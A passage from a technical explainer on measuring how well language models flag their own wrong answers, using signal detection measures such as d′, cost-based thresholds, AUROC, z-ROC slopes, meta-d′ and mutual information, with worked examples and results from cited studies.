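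### When low precision is still useful

On average, a user has to check 1/precision flagged answers to find one error. At an error rate of 1%, a user would have to check about 19 flagged answers per error in the 60-answer example, compared with 100 answers picked at random. If each check takes two minutes, that is about 40 minutes per error instead of more than three hours. Whether finding an error is worth 40 minutes depends on how much harm it would do.

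*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranks 46,479 English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by their risk of error. A panel of language models found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 translations ranked riskiest, compared with an estimated 2.9% of the whole collection. Most of the 500 had no major error, but a reviewer who started with them would find such errors almost ten times as fast as one who picked translations at random.

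However, those 500 translations would contain only about a tenth of the major errors. Reviewing the riskiest 40% of the collection would catch 63% of the major errors, but precision would drop to about 5%. A reviewer with only a week would prefer the first threshold, and a publisher who needs an accurate edition might prefer the second.

Better flags can also raise precision without lowering the hit rate. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) compares three ways of using language models to find errors in radiology reports. Precision rose from 6.3% with the simplest method to 15.9% with the most elaborate, or from about 16 flags per real error to about 6. The most elaborate method found at least as many real errors in the same reports, so the hit rate did not fall, while the false-alarm rate did. This means d′ increased, because a higher threshold alone would have lowered both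 rates.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let C_miss be the cost of leaving a wrong answer unflagged, and C_false alarm the cost of flagging a right one, each measured against the correct decision. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when:

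**p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)**

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the model should flag every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

To turn this rule into a flagging threshold, we need the odds of error at a particular level of suspicion x. In the two-curve model, these are the prior odds times the ratio of the heights of the two curves at x, which is exp(d′x − d′²/2). At the best threshold, the odds of error equal C_false alarm/C_miss. Solving for x and subtracting d′/2 gives the best value of c:

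**c = [ln((1 − π)/π) + ln(C_false alarm/C_miss)] / d′**

Rare errors raise the threshold and costly misses lower it, as they do for the baggage screener. When the two costs are equal, the second logarithm is zero, and the formula reduces to the one that *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives for a person trying to make as few mistakes as possible in telling two stimuli apart.

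Maniscalco and colleagues also derive the best rules for judging one's own answers. In one example, a person earns 1 point for high confidence in a right answer, 5.37 points for low confidence in a wrong one, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to report high confidence only when the chance of being right is above 84.3%. The cost rule gives the same cut-off, because it flags an answer when the chance of error exceeds 1/(1 + 5.37) = 15.7%.

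The next table applies the rule to the 60-answer example, with d′ fixed at 1.47 and an error rate of 25%:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Flag if chance of error exceeds | H | F | Precision | Errors among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 | 85% | 21% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.50 | 0.07 | 71% | 15% |
| 3 times | 25% | 0.77 | 0.23 | 53% | 9% |
| 10 times | 9% | 0.94 | 0.53 | 37% | 4% |

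The model separates wrong answers from right ones equally well in every row. At the threshold that best suits each user, its precision is 85% for a user who most wants to avoid false alarms and 37% for one who most wants to avoid missing errors. The model's actual threshold, c = 0.48, corresponds to a cut-off of about 40%, which would suit a user for whom a miss is about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

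Precision is always higher than the cut-off in the second column. The cut-off applies to the least suspect answer that still gets a flag, while precision is an average over all flagged answers, most of which are more suspect. Someone who wants to check an answer only if it is more likely wrong than right should therefore stop lowering the threshold before precision falls to 50%. At that point, many of the flagged answers would be more likely right than wrong.

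When errors are rare, precision can be very low even at the best threshold. With the same d′, an error rate of 1% and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is almost halfway between the two curves, and about 3% of flagged answers are wrong. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the best threshold would be so high that the model would flag fewer than 1% of its errors.

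Applying the rule directly to a model's stated confidence works only if that confidence is well calibrated. Otherwise, an evaluator can try each possible threshold on a set of marked answers and choose the one with the lowest average cost per answer:

π(1 − H) × C_miss + (1 − π)F × C_false alarm

This requires a realistic π, which should come from the answers users will see rather than from the test. It doesn't require calibrated confidence or normal curves.

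### The cost rule in code review

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to a model that looks for bugs in proposed changes to software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wanted the reviewer to report a finding only when its expected benefit outweighs its expected cost:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

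Here someone has to verify every finding, whether or not it is correct, so verification is a separate cost and C_false alarm covers only the additional damage. Setting the expression to zero gives a cut-off of:

(C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

If missing a real bug would lose 60 minutes, verification takes 5 and a false alarm wastes another 10, the reviewer should report any finding with more than a 15/70 (about 21%) chance of being correct. This is the earlier rule with the verification time added to the time lost to a false alarm and subtracted from the time lost to a miss.

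Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower hit rate to gain higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. One false alarm can lead a developer to ignore later flags that are right, an effect that is easy to overlook when each flag is considered separately. Developers can also move the threshold by instructing the tool to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between. For automated checks used during training, no person has to read each flag, so hit rate matters more than precision and oversensitivity is acceptable.

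In use, developers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on code written by people, and after 46% of its comments on code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures are only rough substitutes for precision, since a developer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. The reviewer and the agent are the same underlying model, so the lower figure may mean that the model is worse at finding its own mistakes. It could also mean that Codex's code contained fewer bugs, or that the reviewer had a lower threshold for commenting on it. We would need H and F for each kind of code to tell these explanations apart.

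## Do right and wrong answers fit the normal curves that d′ assumes?

The value of d′ stays the same at every flagging threshold only if the model's suspicion follows a normal curve for right answers and another of equal spread for wrong ones. Otherwise, d′ can change just because the model flags answers more readily. Fleming and Lau base their doubts about using d′ for judgments of one's own answers on a proof Galvin and colleagues published in 2003.

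### Why sorting answers into right and wrong distorts the curves

The proof concerns tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a person watches a noisy screen and says whether a faint light appeared. The evidence on each trial is a number X that fits the two-curve model exactly. The curve for trials with a light is centered d′ higher than the curve for trials without one. The person says "present" when X exceeds a decision threshold, and feels confident when X is far from that threshold on either side.

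Among the "present" answers, the right ones come from the part of the light curve above the decision threshold, and the wrong ones come from the part of the no-light curve above it. Both are normal curves with one side cut off. The wrong answers bunch up just above the threshold because only a tail of their curve is left, while the right answers include most of their curve and spread out much further.

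If d′ is 2 and the decision threshold is halfway between the curves, the person gets 84% of trials right. The distance of X from the threshold has a standard deviation of 0.79 for right answers and 0.45 for wrong ones. Suppose the person flags every answer for which X is within some distance of the threshold:

| Flag if X is within | H | F | d′ of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 8% | 0.97 |
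| 1 | 86% | 41% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 99% | 81% | 1.50 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the d′ of the flags rises by half as the person flags more.

In *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013) calculated type 2 d′ under this model with type 1 d′ fixed at 1. Even when they kept every hit and false-alarm rate between 5% and 95%, type 2 d′ could be 0.40 or 0.95, depending on where the person placed the thresholds for answering and for confidence. With more extreme thresholds, it could be negative or higher than type 1 d′. They note that Evans and Azzopardi (2007) had also found in experiments that type 2 d′ varied strongly with people's willingness to report high confidence.

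### What unequal spread does to d′

Unequal spread alone is enough to cause trouble, even if both curves are perfectly normal. Suppose the suspicion of right answers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while for wrong answers both the mean and the standard deviation are 1.25. At a flagging threshold t:

z(F) = −t

z(H) = (1.25 − t)/1.25 = 1 − 0.8t

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1 + 0.2t

The computed d′ therefore depends on the threshold:

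| t | F | H | z(F) | z(H) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | −1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 27% | −2 | −0.6 | 1.4 |

If changing the prompt only made the model more reluctant to flag, moving t from 0 to 2, an evaluator using d′ would wrongly conclude that the second prompt had made the model better at recognising its errors.

More data doesn't fix this problem. If each prompt were tested on its own set of 250 wrong answers and 2,500 right ones, the false difference of 0.4 would be statistically significant about four times in five. A confidence interval for d′ accounts for chance variation in the two rates, but not for a wrong model of the curves. The problem also can't be detected from a single pair of rates.

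Errors of this size occur in practice. *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) reanalysed 11 datasets in which people reported whether they saw a target. The evidence usually varied more when the target was present, with a standard deviation about 1.5 times as large on average. The mean d′ was 1.85, but a version that allows for unequal spread gave 1.43 using confidence ratings and 1.36 using response times. The overestimate was larger for people with stricter thresholds, as the unequal-variance model predicts.

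These people were detecting targets, not judging their own answers. Miyoshi and colleagues also suggest that part of the gap arises because confidence and response time may carry less information about accuracy than the equal-spread model assumes.

### Graded scores reveal the shape

To see the shape of the curves, an evaluator needs H and F at several thresholds. Getting these requires a graded score, such as a suspicion rating or the probabilities the model gave to Yes and No.

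Changing the instructions is a less reliable way to get several thresholds. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) told two models to be conservative, and they declined 8 to 11% of the questions. Their thresholds hardly moved, but they separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat less well.

Plotting H against F at every threshold gives the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). The curve requires no assumptions about the shape of the distributions, and a user can read off the hit rate at any acceptable false-alarm rate. However, it doesn't give a single summary number, and it is jagged when there are few wrong answers.

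**AUROC** is the area under this curve. Fleming and Lau recommend it over type 2 d′ because it doesn't require normal curves or equal spread, but it needs a scale with enough levels. In the example above, the true AUROC is 0.78, but joining the three points in the table with straight lines gives 0.76, and using only the point at t = 2 gives 0.63. With a single point, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so it again depends on the threshold.

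AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. A signal with equal spread and a d′ of 1.10 has the same AUROC as the example signal. If a user can accept flags on only 2.3% of right answers, the equal-spread signal catches 19% of the errors and the example signal catches 27%. If the user can accept flags on 50% of right answers, the equal-spread signal catches 87% and the example signal catches 84%.

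The **z-ROC slope** shows whether the two distributions have different spreads. If both are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope, s, is the standard deviation for right answers divided by that for wrong ones. In the example, z(H) falls by 0.8 each time z(F) falls by 1, so s is 0.8, or 1/1.25. When s is 1, d′ is the same at every threshold. As the threshold gets stricter, d′ rises if s is below 1 and falls if s is above 1.

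Once the slope is known, **d_a** corrects for it:

**d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]**

d_a is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When s = 1, it equals d′. In the example, d_a is 1.10 at all three thresholds. It converts to AUROC with the same formula as d′, Φ(d_a/√2), which gives 0.78 here.

d_a still assumes normal curves, though in a weaker sense than it may seem. The ROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a skewed confidence scale is no problem in itself. It is enough if some stretching of the scale would make both distributions normal. Galvin and colleagues proved that, in the two-choice model, no stretching can do this exactly.

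The larger practical problem is that the slope is hard to estimate when there are few wrong answers. In the 60-answer example, with 15 wrong answers and 45 right ones, the 95% interval around a slope of 1 would run from about 0.65 to 1.53, even if the curves were normal and the evaluator could see every score exactly. With so few wrong answers, d_a avoids the doubtful assumption that the slope is 1 but depends on a very uncertain estimate of it, so AUROC is the safer choice.

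*Sensitivity or Criterion?* also uses a graded score alongside d′. Dong and colleagues give each question an evidence score, then measure how steeply a model's rate of saying Yes changes with that score and at what score the model switches answers. They compare the steepness with d′ and the switching point with c, which gives them a second measure of each quantity. Their formulas for d′ and c still assume equal spread.

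### Token probability in small open models

Cacioli measured the shape of the curves for language models in two studies, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the score. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3-8B on 8,000 factual questions, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven settings of *temperature*, which controls how often a model chooses less probable words, for a total of 168,000 answers.

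The published slopes run from 0.52 to 0.84. Cacioli counts trust in a right answer as a hit, so the slopes for error flags are the reciprocals, 1.19 to 1.92. Token probability varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. Cacioli suggests this is because a model knows some facts very well and others only barely, while its wrong answers are best guesses with middling probabilities.

The exact slopes are doubtful, however, because they depend on how the scores were grouped. Cacioli divided the range of log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, which left some bins nearly empty. When the bins held equal numbers of answers instead, d_a hardly changed for the base model, but for Mistral its range across temperatures fell from 1.68–2.15 to 1.45–1.59. Cacioli considers the lower values more reliable.

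Comparing d_a with AUROC confirms that something was wrong. At a temperature of 1, Mistral's d_a of 1.97 on TriviaQA predicts an AUROC of 0.92, but the reported value was 0.71. For the base model, the line through the z-ROC points gave a slope of 0.78, while a direct fit of two normal curves gave 1.17. These two estimates of the same ratio disagree about whether right or wrong answers vary more. (The paper also prints the d_a formula with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F), so anyone using it should check which ratio s stands for.)

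The later study, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reanalysed these answers, corrected some marking errors, added Gemma-2-9B, and used eight bins with equal numbers of answers at a temperature of 1. The z-ROC lines were now nearly straight, with an R² of 0.988 to 1.000, where 1 is perfectly straight. The slopes were closer to 1, ranging from 0.78 to 1.18 on TriviaQA and from 0.87 to 1.30 on Natural Questions, and ranked the models in the same order on both datasets.

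The table gives the TriviaQA results, with the slopes inverted to apply to error flags. The last two columns show the d′ that an evaluator would compute at two false-alarm rates, calculated from Cacioli's slope and d_a:

| | Slope for error flags | d_a | AUROC | d′ if F = 5% | d′ if F = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.10 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
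| Llama-3-8B base | 0.85 | 1.47 | 0.85 | 1.62 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

These values of d_a predict every measured AUROC to within 0.01, which makes the later slopes much more credible than the earlier ones. The marking corrections are unlikely to explain the difference, because the equal-count bins already gave a slope of 1.18 for the base model with the original marking, close to the earlier study's direct fit of 1.17.

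When the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers flagged) rises from 5% to 50%, Mistral's d′ increases by more than half, while Gemma's barely changes. Mistral would have a lower d′ than Gemma if both models had a 5% false-alarm rate, but a higher one at 50%. Both rankings are correct, because Gemma would catch more errors at the strict threshold and Mistral would catch more at the loose one. A single d′ can't show that the ranking depends on the threshold.

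A high R² is weaker evidence of normality than it looks, because curves that aren't normal can also give a nearly straight z-ROC. In the faint-light example, the curves are cut off on one side and so can't be normal. If we divide those answers into eight equal groups by their distance from the decision threshold, the z-ROC still has an R² of 0.999, with a slope of about 1.2. A high R² does mean that the slope and d_a summarise the rates well over the range tested, which is usually all an evaluator needs.

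### Temperature

Cacioli's first study tested whether changing a model's temperature shifts only its threshold, and found that it also changed how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the threshold measure c moved, and AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 in all six combinations of model and question set. Accuracy fell at the same time. For the base Llama model on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while accuracy dropped from 59% to 34%.

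Raising the temperature changes which answers the model gives without adding information to the model, so the sets of right and wrong answers differ between temperatures. In a human experiment, by contrast, changing the reward for a hit doesn't change the stimulus.

The later study supports this result for only one model. It measured the share of uncertainty about correctness that token probability removes, from 0 to 1. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, this share varied by 0.10 for the base Llama model but by less than 0.03 for the other three. Some of the earlier rise in AUROC may therefore have come from the equal-width bins, which were emptiest at low temperatures. Keeping the temperature fixed is still safest when comparing values of d′.

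### Does the proof apply to open-ended questions?

The proof by Galvin and colleagues assumes that one threshold divides a single scale of evidence into two answers. Open-ended trivia questions don't fit this assumption, because a model that answers "Sheffield" could have given thousands of other answers. For these questions, the proof doesn't establish that suspicion must be non-normal or differ in spread between right and wrong answers.

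But someone still has to measure whether the curves are normal and have equal spread. Cacioli's results suggest that unequal spread is common for token probability, and that which curve is wider varies from model to model. Those results cover only four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one kind of signal. Stated confidence, or a classifier that reads a model's activations, could have curves of quite different shapes.

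The proof is more relevant when a language model chooses between two options. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a model compares the contrast or size of two stimuli, or sorts shapes into two categories. Confidence calculated from the model's scores for the possible answers separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90 for contrast, 0.66 for size and 0.77 for shape. The proof still doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that every trial is equally hard. In the contrast task, the strength of the stimulus alone gave an AUROC of 0.88, which means much of the separation could come from some comparisons being easier than others.

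AUROC also has a limitation in two-choice tasks. Barrett and colleagues show that the whole type 2 ROC curve changes with the threshold for the first answer, even for an observer who uses all the evidence. They favor meta-d′, which compares the confidence ratings with those of an ideal observer.

### When a single d′ is still a fair summary

A single d′ is most reliable when the model's threshold is near the halfway point, where c = 0. There, d′ is within 1% of d_a if the slope is 0.8, and about 5% above it if one curve has twice the spread of the other.

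Comparing two models by d′ is also fair if they flag about the same share of their right answers. At the same F, the model with the higher d′ has the higher H, whatever the shape of the curves. The comparison may not hold at other false-alarm rates.

When the models' false-alarm rates differ, an evaluator can estimate how much the slope might affect the comparison. If both models have a slope of s, moving one to the other's false-alarm rate changes its d′ by (s − 1) times the change in z(F). If the gap in d′ between the models is much larger than this for every plausible slope, unequal spread can't explain the gap.

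The three commercial models that Park and colleagues tested fail this check. Each gave only a Yes or No, so their slopes are unknown, and their false-alarm rates ranged from 3% to 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's d′ was 0.27 higher than Gemini 3 Flash's. At a common false-alarm rate, the gap would be 0.44 if both slopes were 0.8, but only 0.05 if both were 1.25. Claude and GPT 5.2 had almost the same d′, but Claude would be ahead by about 0.14 if both slopes were 0.8, and GPT 5.2 would be ahead by about 0.16 if both were 1.25.

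## Should the score be adjusted for how well the model does the task?

In a two-choice task, a model uses the same evidence to answer and to judge whether the answer is right. Better evidence raises accuracy and makes the remaining errors easier to spot. A model that is good at the task therefore tends to score well at checking its answers, even if it doesn't make full use of its evidence. Psychologists correct for this with a score called meta-d′, and several recent papers have applied the correction to language models.

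### Better evidence makes errors easier to spot

The earlier example of the faint light shows how large the effect is. The person's *type 1 d′* measures how well the evidence separates trials with a light from trials without one. If the decision threshold is at the halfway point and the person's confidence makes the best use of this evidence, the type 1 d′ determines the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones:

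| Type 1 d′ | Answers right | AUROC for right against wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

In every row, the person judges the answers as well as the evidence allows, so AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.90 only because the light gets easier to see.

At a d′ of 0, the person is guessing. Fleming and Lau point out that the right answers are then right by chance, so nothing could separate them from the wrong ones. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, gives the same explanation for tasks of middling difficulty, where some answers are still guesses and even an ideal observer can't predict which guesses will be right.

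### How meta-d′ is fitted

Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012. It is the type 1 d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings in an ideal observer, one whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the answer.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and gets 84% of each kind right. It flags 116 of its 160 wrong answers and 330 of its 840 right ones, so H is 72.5% and F is 39.3%. The fitting goes as follows:

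1. Calculate the type 1 d′ from the answers alone. The model says "yes" to 84% of the questions where that is right and 16% of those where it is wrong, so d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) = 1.99.
2. Choose a candidate value m for meta-d′. Imagine an ideal observer with a type 1 d′ of m and the same relative bias toward one answer, measured by c/d′. The bias is 0 here.
3. Let this observer flag every answer for which the evidence is within a distance k of the decision threshold. Its flag rates are then F = 1 − Φ(m/2 − k)/Φ(m/2) and H = 1 − Φ(−m/2 − k)/Φ(−m/2).
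4. Adjust k until F matches the model's 39.3%, and compare H with the model's 72.5%. If they differ, try another m.

| Candidate meta-d′ | H when F = 39.3% |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.9% |
| 1.4 | 72.4% |
| 1.99 | 84.5% |

The model's meta-d′ is therefore about 1.4. With several confidence levels, no candidate can match all the rates exactly, so a program finds the meta-d′ and confidence thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable.

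The *efficiency ratio*, which most papers call the M-ratio, is meta-d′ divided by the type 1 d′. For this model it is 1.4/1.99, or about 0.7. Fleming and Lau read a ratio of 0.7 as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the evidence lost between the answer and the confidence judgment. An ideal observer with this model's accuracy would have caught 84.5% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate, compared with the model's 72.5%.

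Dividing the flags' ordinary d′ by the type 1 d′ would be simpler but misleading, because it would make perfect use of the evidence look inefficient. In this example, the flags have an ordinary d′ of 0.87. The ideal observer's flags would have an ordinary d′ of only 1.29, which is 0.65 of its type 1 d′. Meta-d′ avoids this problem because it is on the same scale as the type 1 d′.

The ratio can exceed 1 if the model learns something new after answering. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, simulated an answerer with a d′ of 1 and a checker that had a noisy copy of the answerer's evidence plus a separate clue. The ratio was 1.7 when the clue was weak and 4.5 when it was strong. A language model that looks up the facts after answering could exceed 1 for the same reason. Dayan notes that the answerer's d′ is a poor baseline in such cases, because most of the checker's information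 comes from elsewhere.

### Three models on three two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, fitted meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model did 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others, and rated its confidence from 1 to 5 every time. The table lists the results in order of type 1 d′:

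| Model and task | Type 1 d′ | Efficiency ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, positive or negative | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, missing word | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek, speech or writing | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
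| DeepSeek, missing word | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, missing word | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every ratio and its entire 95% interval were below 1. By this measure, no model made full use of its evidence when rating its confidence.

AUROC mostly falls as d′ falls, with a rank correlation of 0.9. This matters most when comparing one model across tasks. GPT-5's ratio was almost the same for classifying text as positive or negative as for classifying it as speech or writing, so it used about the same share of the evidence on both tasks. But its AUROC was 0.87 on the first task and 0.73 on the second, which was harder. AUROC alone would therefore suggest that GPT-5 monitored itself much worse on the second task.

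AUROC and the ratio can also rank two results in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive or negative text than Mistral had on speech or writing (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Both differences were statistically significant.

When the models did the same task, AUROC and the ratio led to similar conclusions, usually because the models had similar d′. But on the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the others. GPT-5 led by at least 0.20 in AUROC. It also had the highest ratio, but Servajean and Servajean considered that lead inconclusive because its interval included differences too small to matter.

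Differences in d′ don't explain all of the variation in AUROC. The models used the whole confidence scale only when judging whether text was positive or negative. On the other tasks, their ratings bunched together, which produced many ties and pulled AUROC toward 0.5. Meta-d′ accounts for where the confidence thresholds lie. Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 on the missing-word task would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64 on a fine-grained scale, but the measured AUROC was 0.55. For GPT-5 on the positive-or-negative task, the same calculation gives 0.88, close to the measured 0.87.

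### How far the ratio can be trusted

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures of self-monitoring, including AUROC, meta-d′ and the ratio, on six datasets in which people made two-choice visual judgments and rated their confidence.

To test whether each of 17 measures responds to worse monitoring, Rahnev corrupted some of the confidence ratings, lowering them by one point on right answers and raising them by one point on wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, so all are valid in this sense. When Rahnev altered 2% of trials, the average drop was 0.35 standard deviations for measures based on 50 trials and 1.04 for those based on 400. The standard deviation is the measure's normal fluctuation from one batch of trials to the next. With only 50 trials, a real decline of this size would be hard to tell from chance.

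Rahnev then compared easy trials with hard ones. AUROC was 2.3 standard deviations higher on easy trials and meta-d′ was 2.5 higher, so meta-d′ alone doesn't correct for performance. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of the dependence but overcorrected slightly, leaving the ratio 0.18 standard deviations lower on easy trials. Subtracting d′ instead, as some researchers do, overcorrected more, leaving the difference 0.58 standard deviations lower on easy trials.

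None of the measures was perfect. The ratio, for example, tended to rise when Rahnev recoded the same ratings to make people look more confident. Rahnev still recommends it as a default because no other measure clearly outperformed it.

Guggenmos also found that the ratio fell slightly as d′ rose, in data from 6,912 people. A more serious problem occurs when d′ is small, because dividing by a number near 0 magnifies any error. Even among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials and an accuracy of about 80%, and Rahnev recommends a d′ above 1. The tests by Servajean and Servajean easily meet the recommendations for the number of trials and d′.

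The type 1 d′ can also change with the prompt. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean warned the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 moved its decision threshold in the appropriate direction, but in one case on the missing-word task, its d′ also differed by 41% from its no-warning value. An efficiency ratio measured under one prompt may therefore not apply under another.

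Inferring from a ratio below 1 that a model loses evidence after answering is also risky, though Liu and colleagues do so in their review. Rahnev warns against drawing this conclusion automatically. Confidence thresholds that shift from trial to trial can also lower the ratio, and Fleming and Lau acknowledge that meta-d′ can't distinguish this from noisier evidence. Mixing easy and hard questions raises the ratio, because differences in difficulty make it easier to give right answers high confidence and wrong ones low confidence. The sentences in the tests by Servajean and Servajean probably varied in difficulty, so those ratios may be too high.

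### Why the correction fails for open-ended questions

A model asked which city David Soul comes from isn't choosing between two answers, so it has no type 1 d′ in the sense used above. Researchers can still force the calculation by treating whether the answer is correct as the signal. They count high confidence as one response and low confidence as the other, compute d′ from the resulting table, and fit meta-d′ to the finer confidence levels.

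But in that case, both numbers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which the ordinary d′ of the flags already measures. Cacioli explains that their ratio must then be close to 1 whether the model monitors itself well or badly. Under the two-curve model with equal spread, only chance would move the ratio away from 1, but with real data, unequal spread moves it too. Across Cacioli's models, the ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the z-ROC slopes.

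An earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* presented such ratios as differences in efficiency. Cacioli withdrew them and replaced them with a different measure.

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to improve its confidence on science questions, because science had been its weakest subject by these ratios in previous work. The training had no measurable benefit. Meta-d′ on science was 0.66 before training and 0.54 after. A version trained on all subjects scored 0.59, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two trained versions ran from −0.46 to 0.42, so the test could have missed a large effect.

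To find the reason, Cacioli then gave the untrained model the same 3,000 trivia questions with its weights stored in two number formats, one more compressed than the other. The ratio for arts questions was the lowest of the four subjects in the compressed format, at 0.61, and the highest in the other, at 1.54. The ratio for science was above 1.3 in both, so neither format showed the weakness that the training was meant to fix. The four subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC in both formats, with arts first and science last.

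These ratios are not necessarily informative, even though they are far from 1. The values of d′ were only 0.37 to 0.89, so chance and small differences between the formats could change the ratios a great deal.

### The share of uncertainty removed

Cacioli's replacement, which Dayan had proposed, asks how much a model's confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether its answer is right. If π is the error rate, the uncertainty before we see the confidence is the *entropy* of correctness, measured in bits:

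**entropy = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π)**

It is 1 bit when half the answers are wrong and 0 when all of them are right or all are wrong. The *mutual information* between correctness and confidence is this entropy minus the average entropy that remains once we know the confidence level. Dividing it by the original entropy gives the share of uncertainty removed:

**share removed = mutual information / entropy of correctness**

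The share is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it identifies every error. Computing the share requires only answers marked right or wrong, not normal curves or a two-way decision.

In the earlier 60-answer example, 15 answers were wrong, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. Of the 14 flagged answers, 9 were wrong, so the entropy among them is 0.940 bits. Of the 46 unflagged answers, 6 were wrong, so the entropy among those is 0.559 bits. The weighted average is:

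14/60 × 0.940 + 46/60 × 0.559 = 0.648 bits

The flags therefore remove 0.811 − 0.648 = 0.164 bits, or 20% of the uncertainty.

This estimate is slightly too high, because even random flags will match some errors by luck. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the average information that remains. With 60 answers and a yes/no flag, the correction would be about 0.01 bits, which lowers the share to about 19%.

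On TriviaQA, token probability removed 30% of the uncertainty for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 26% for the instruct version, 21% for Mistral and 15% for Gemma. On Natural Questions, the shares were lower, from 8.5% to 15.7%. Cacioli calls Gemma the least informative on both datasets in the summary, but Mistral has the lowest share on Natural Questions in the published table. On both datasets, the measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC, so it gave no new information about which model's confidence was best.

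Cacioli describes this share as a measure of efficiency, but it doesn't correct for task performance as the ratio does. In Dayan's calculations, an ideal observer with a type 1 d′ of 1 starts with 0.89 bits of uncertainty and can remove only 0.052, or about 6%, so it scores badly even though it uses all of its evidence. Dayan also proposes dividing by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would have. This corrects for performance but again requires a two-choice task.

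The measure also has less support on open-ended questions than Cacioli suggests. Cacioli cites Fitousi's *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (2025) as validating it for tasks with more than two options, but Fitousi concluded that it isn't readily applicable to such tasks without modification, and tested it on people matching faces. The share can still be calculated for trivia answers, since each is either right or wrong, but it hasn't had the same testing there.

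### When to adjust

A user who wants to find a model's errors doesn't need to adjust the score. The user cares about how many errors the flags catch and how many right answers they wrongly flag, not whether the flags are good because the model monitors itself well or because the task makes errors obvious.

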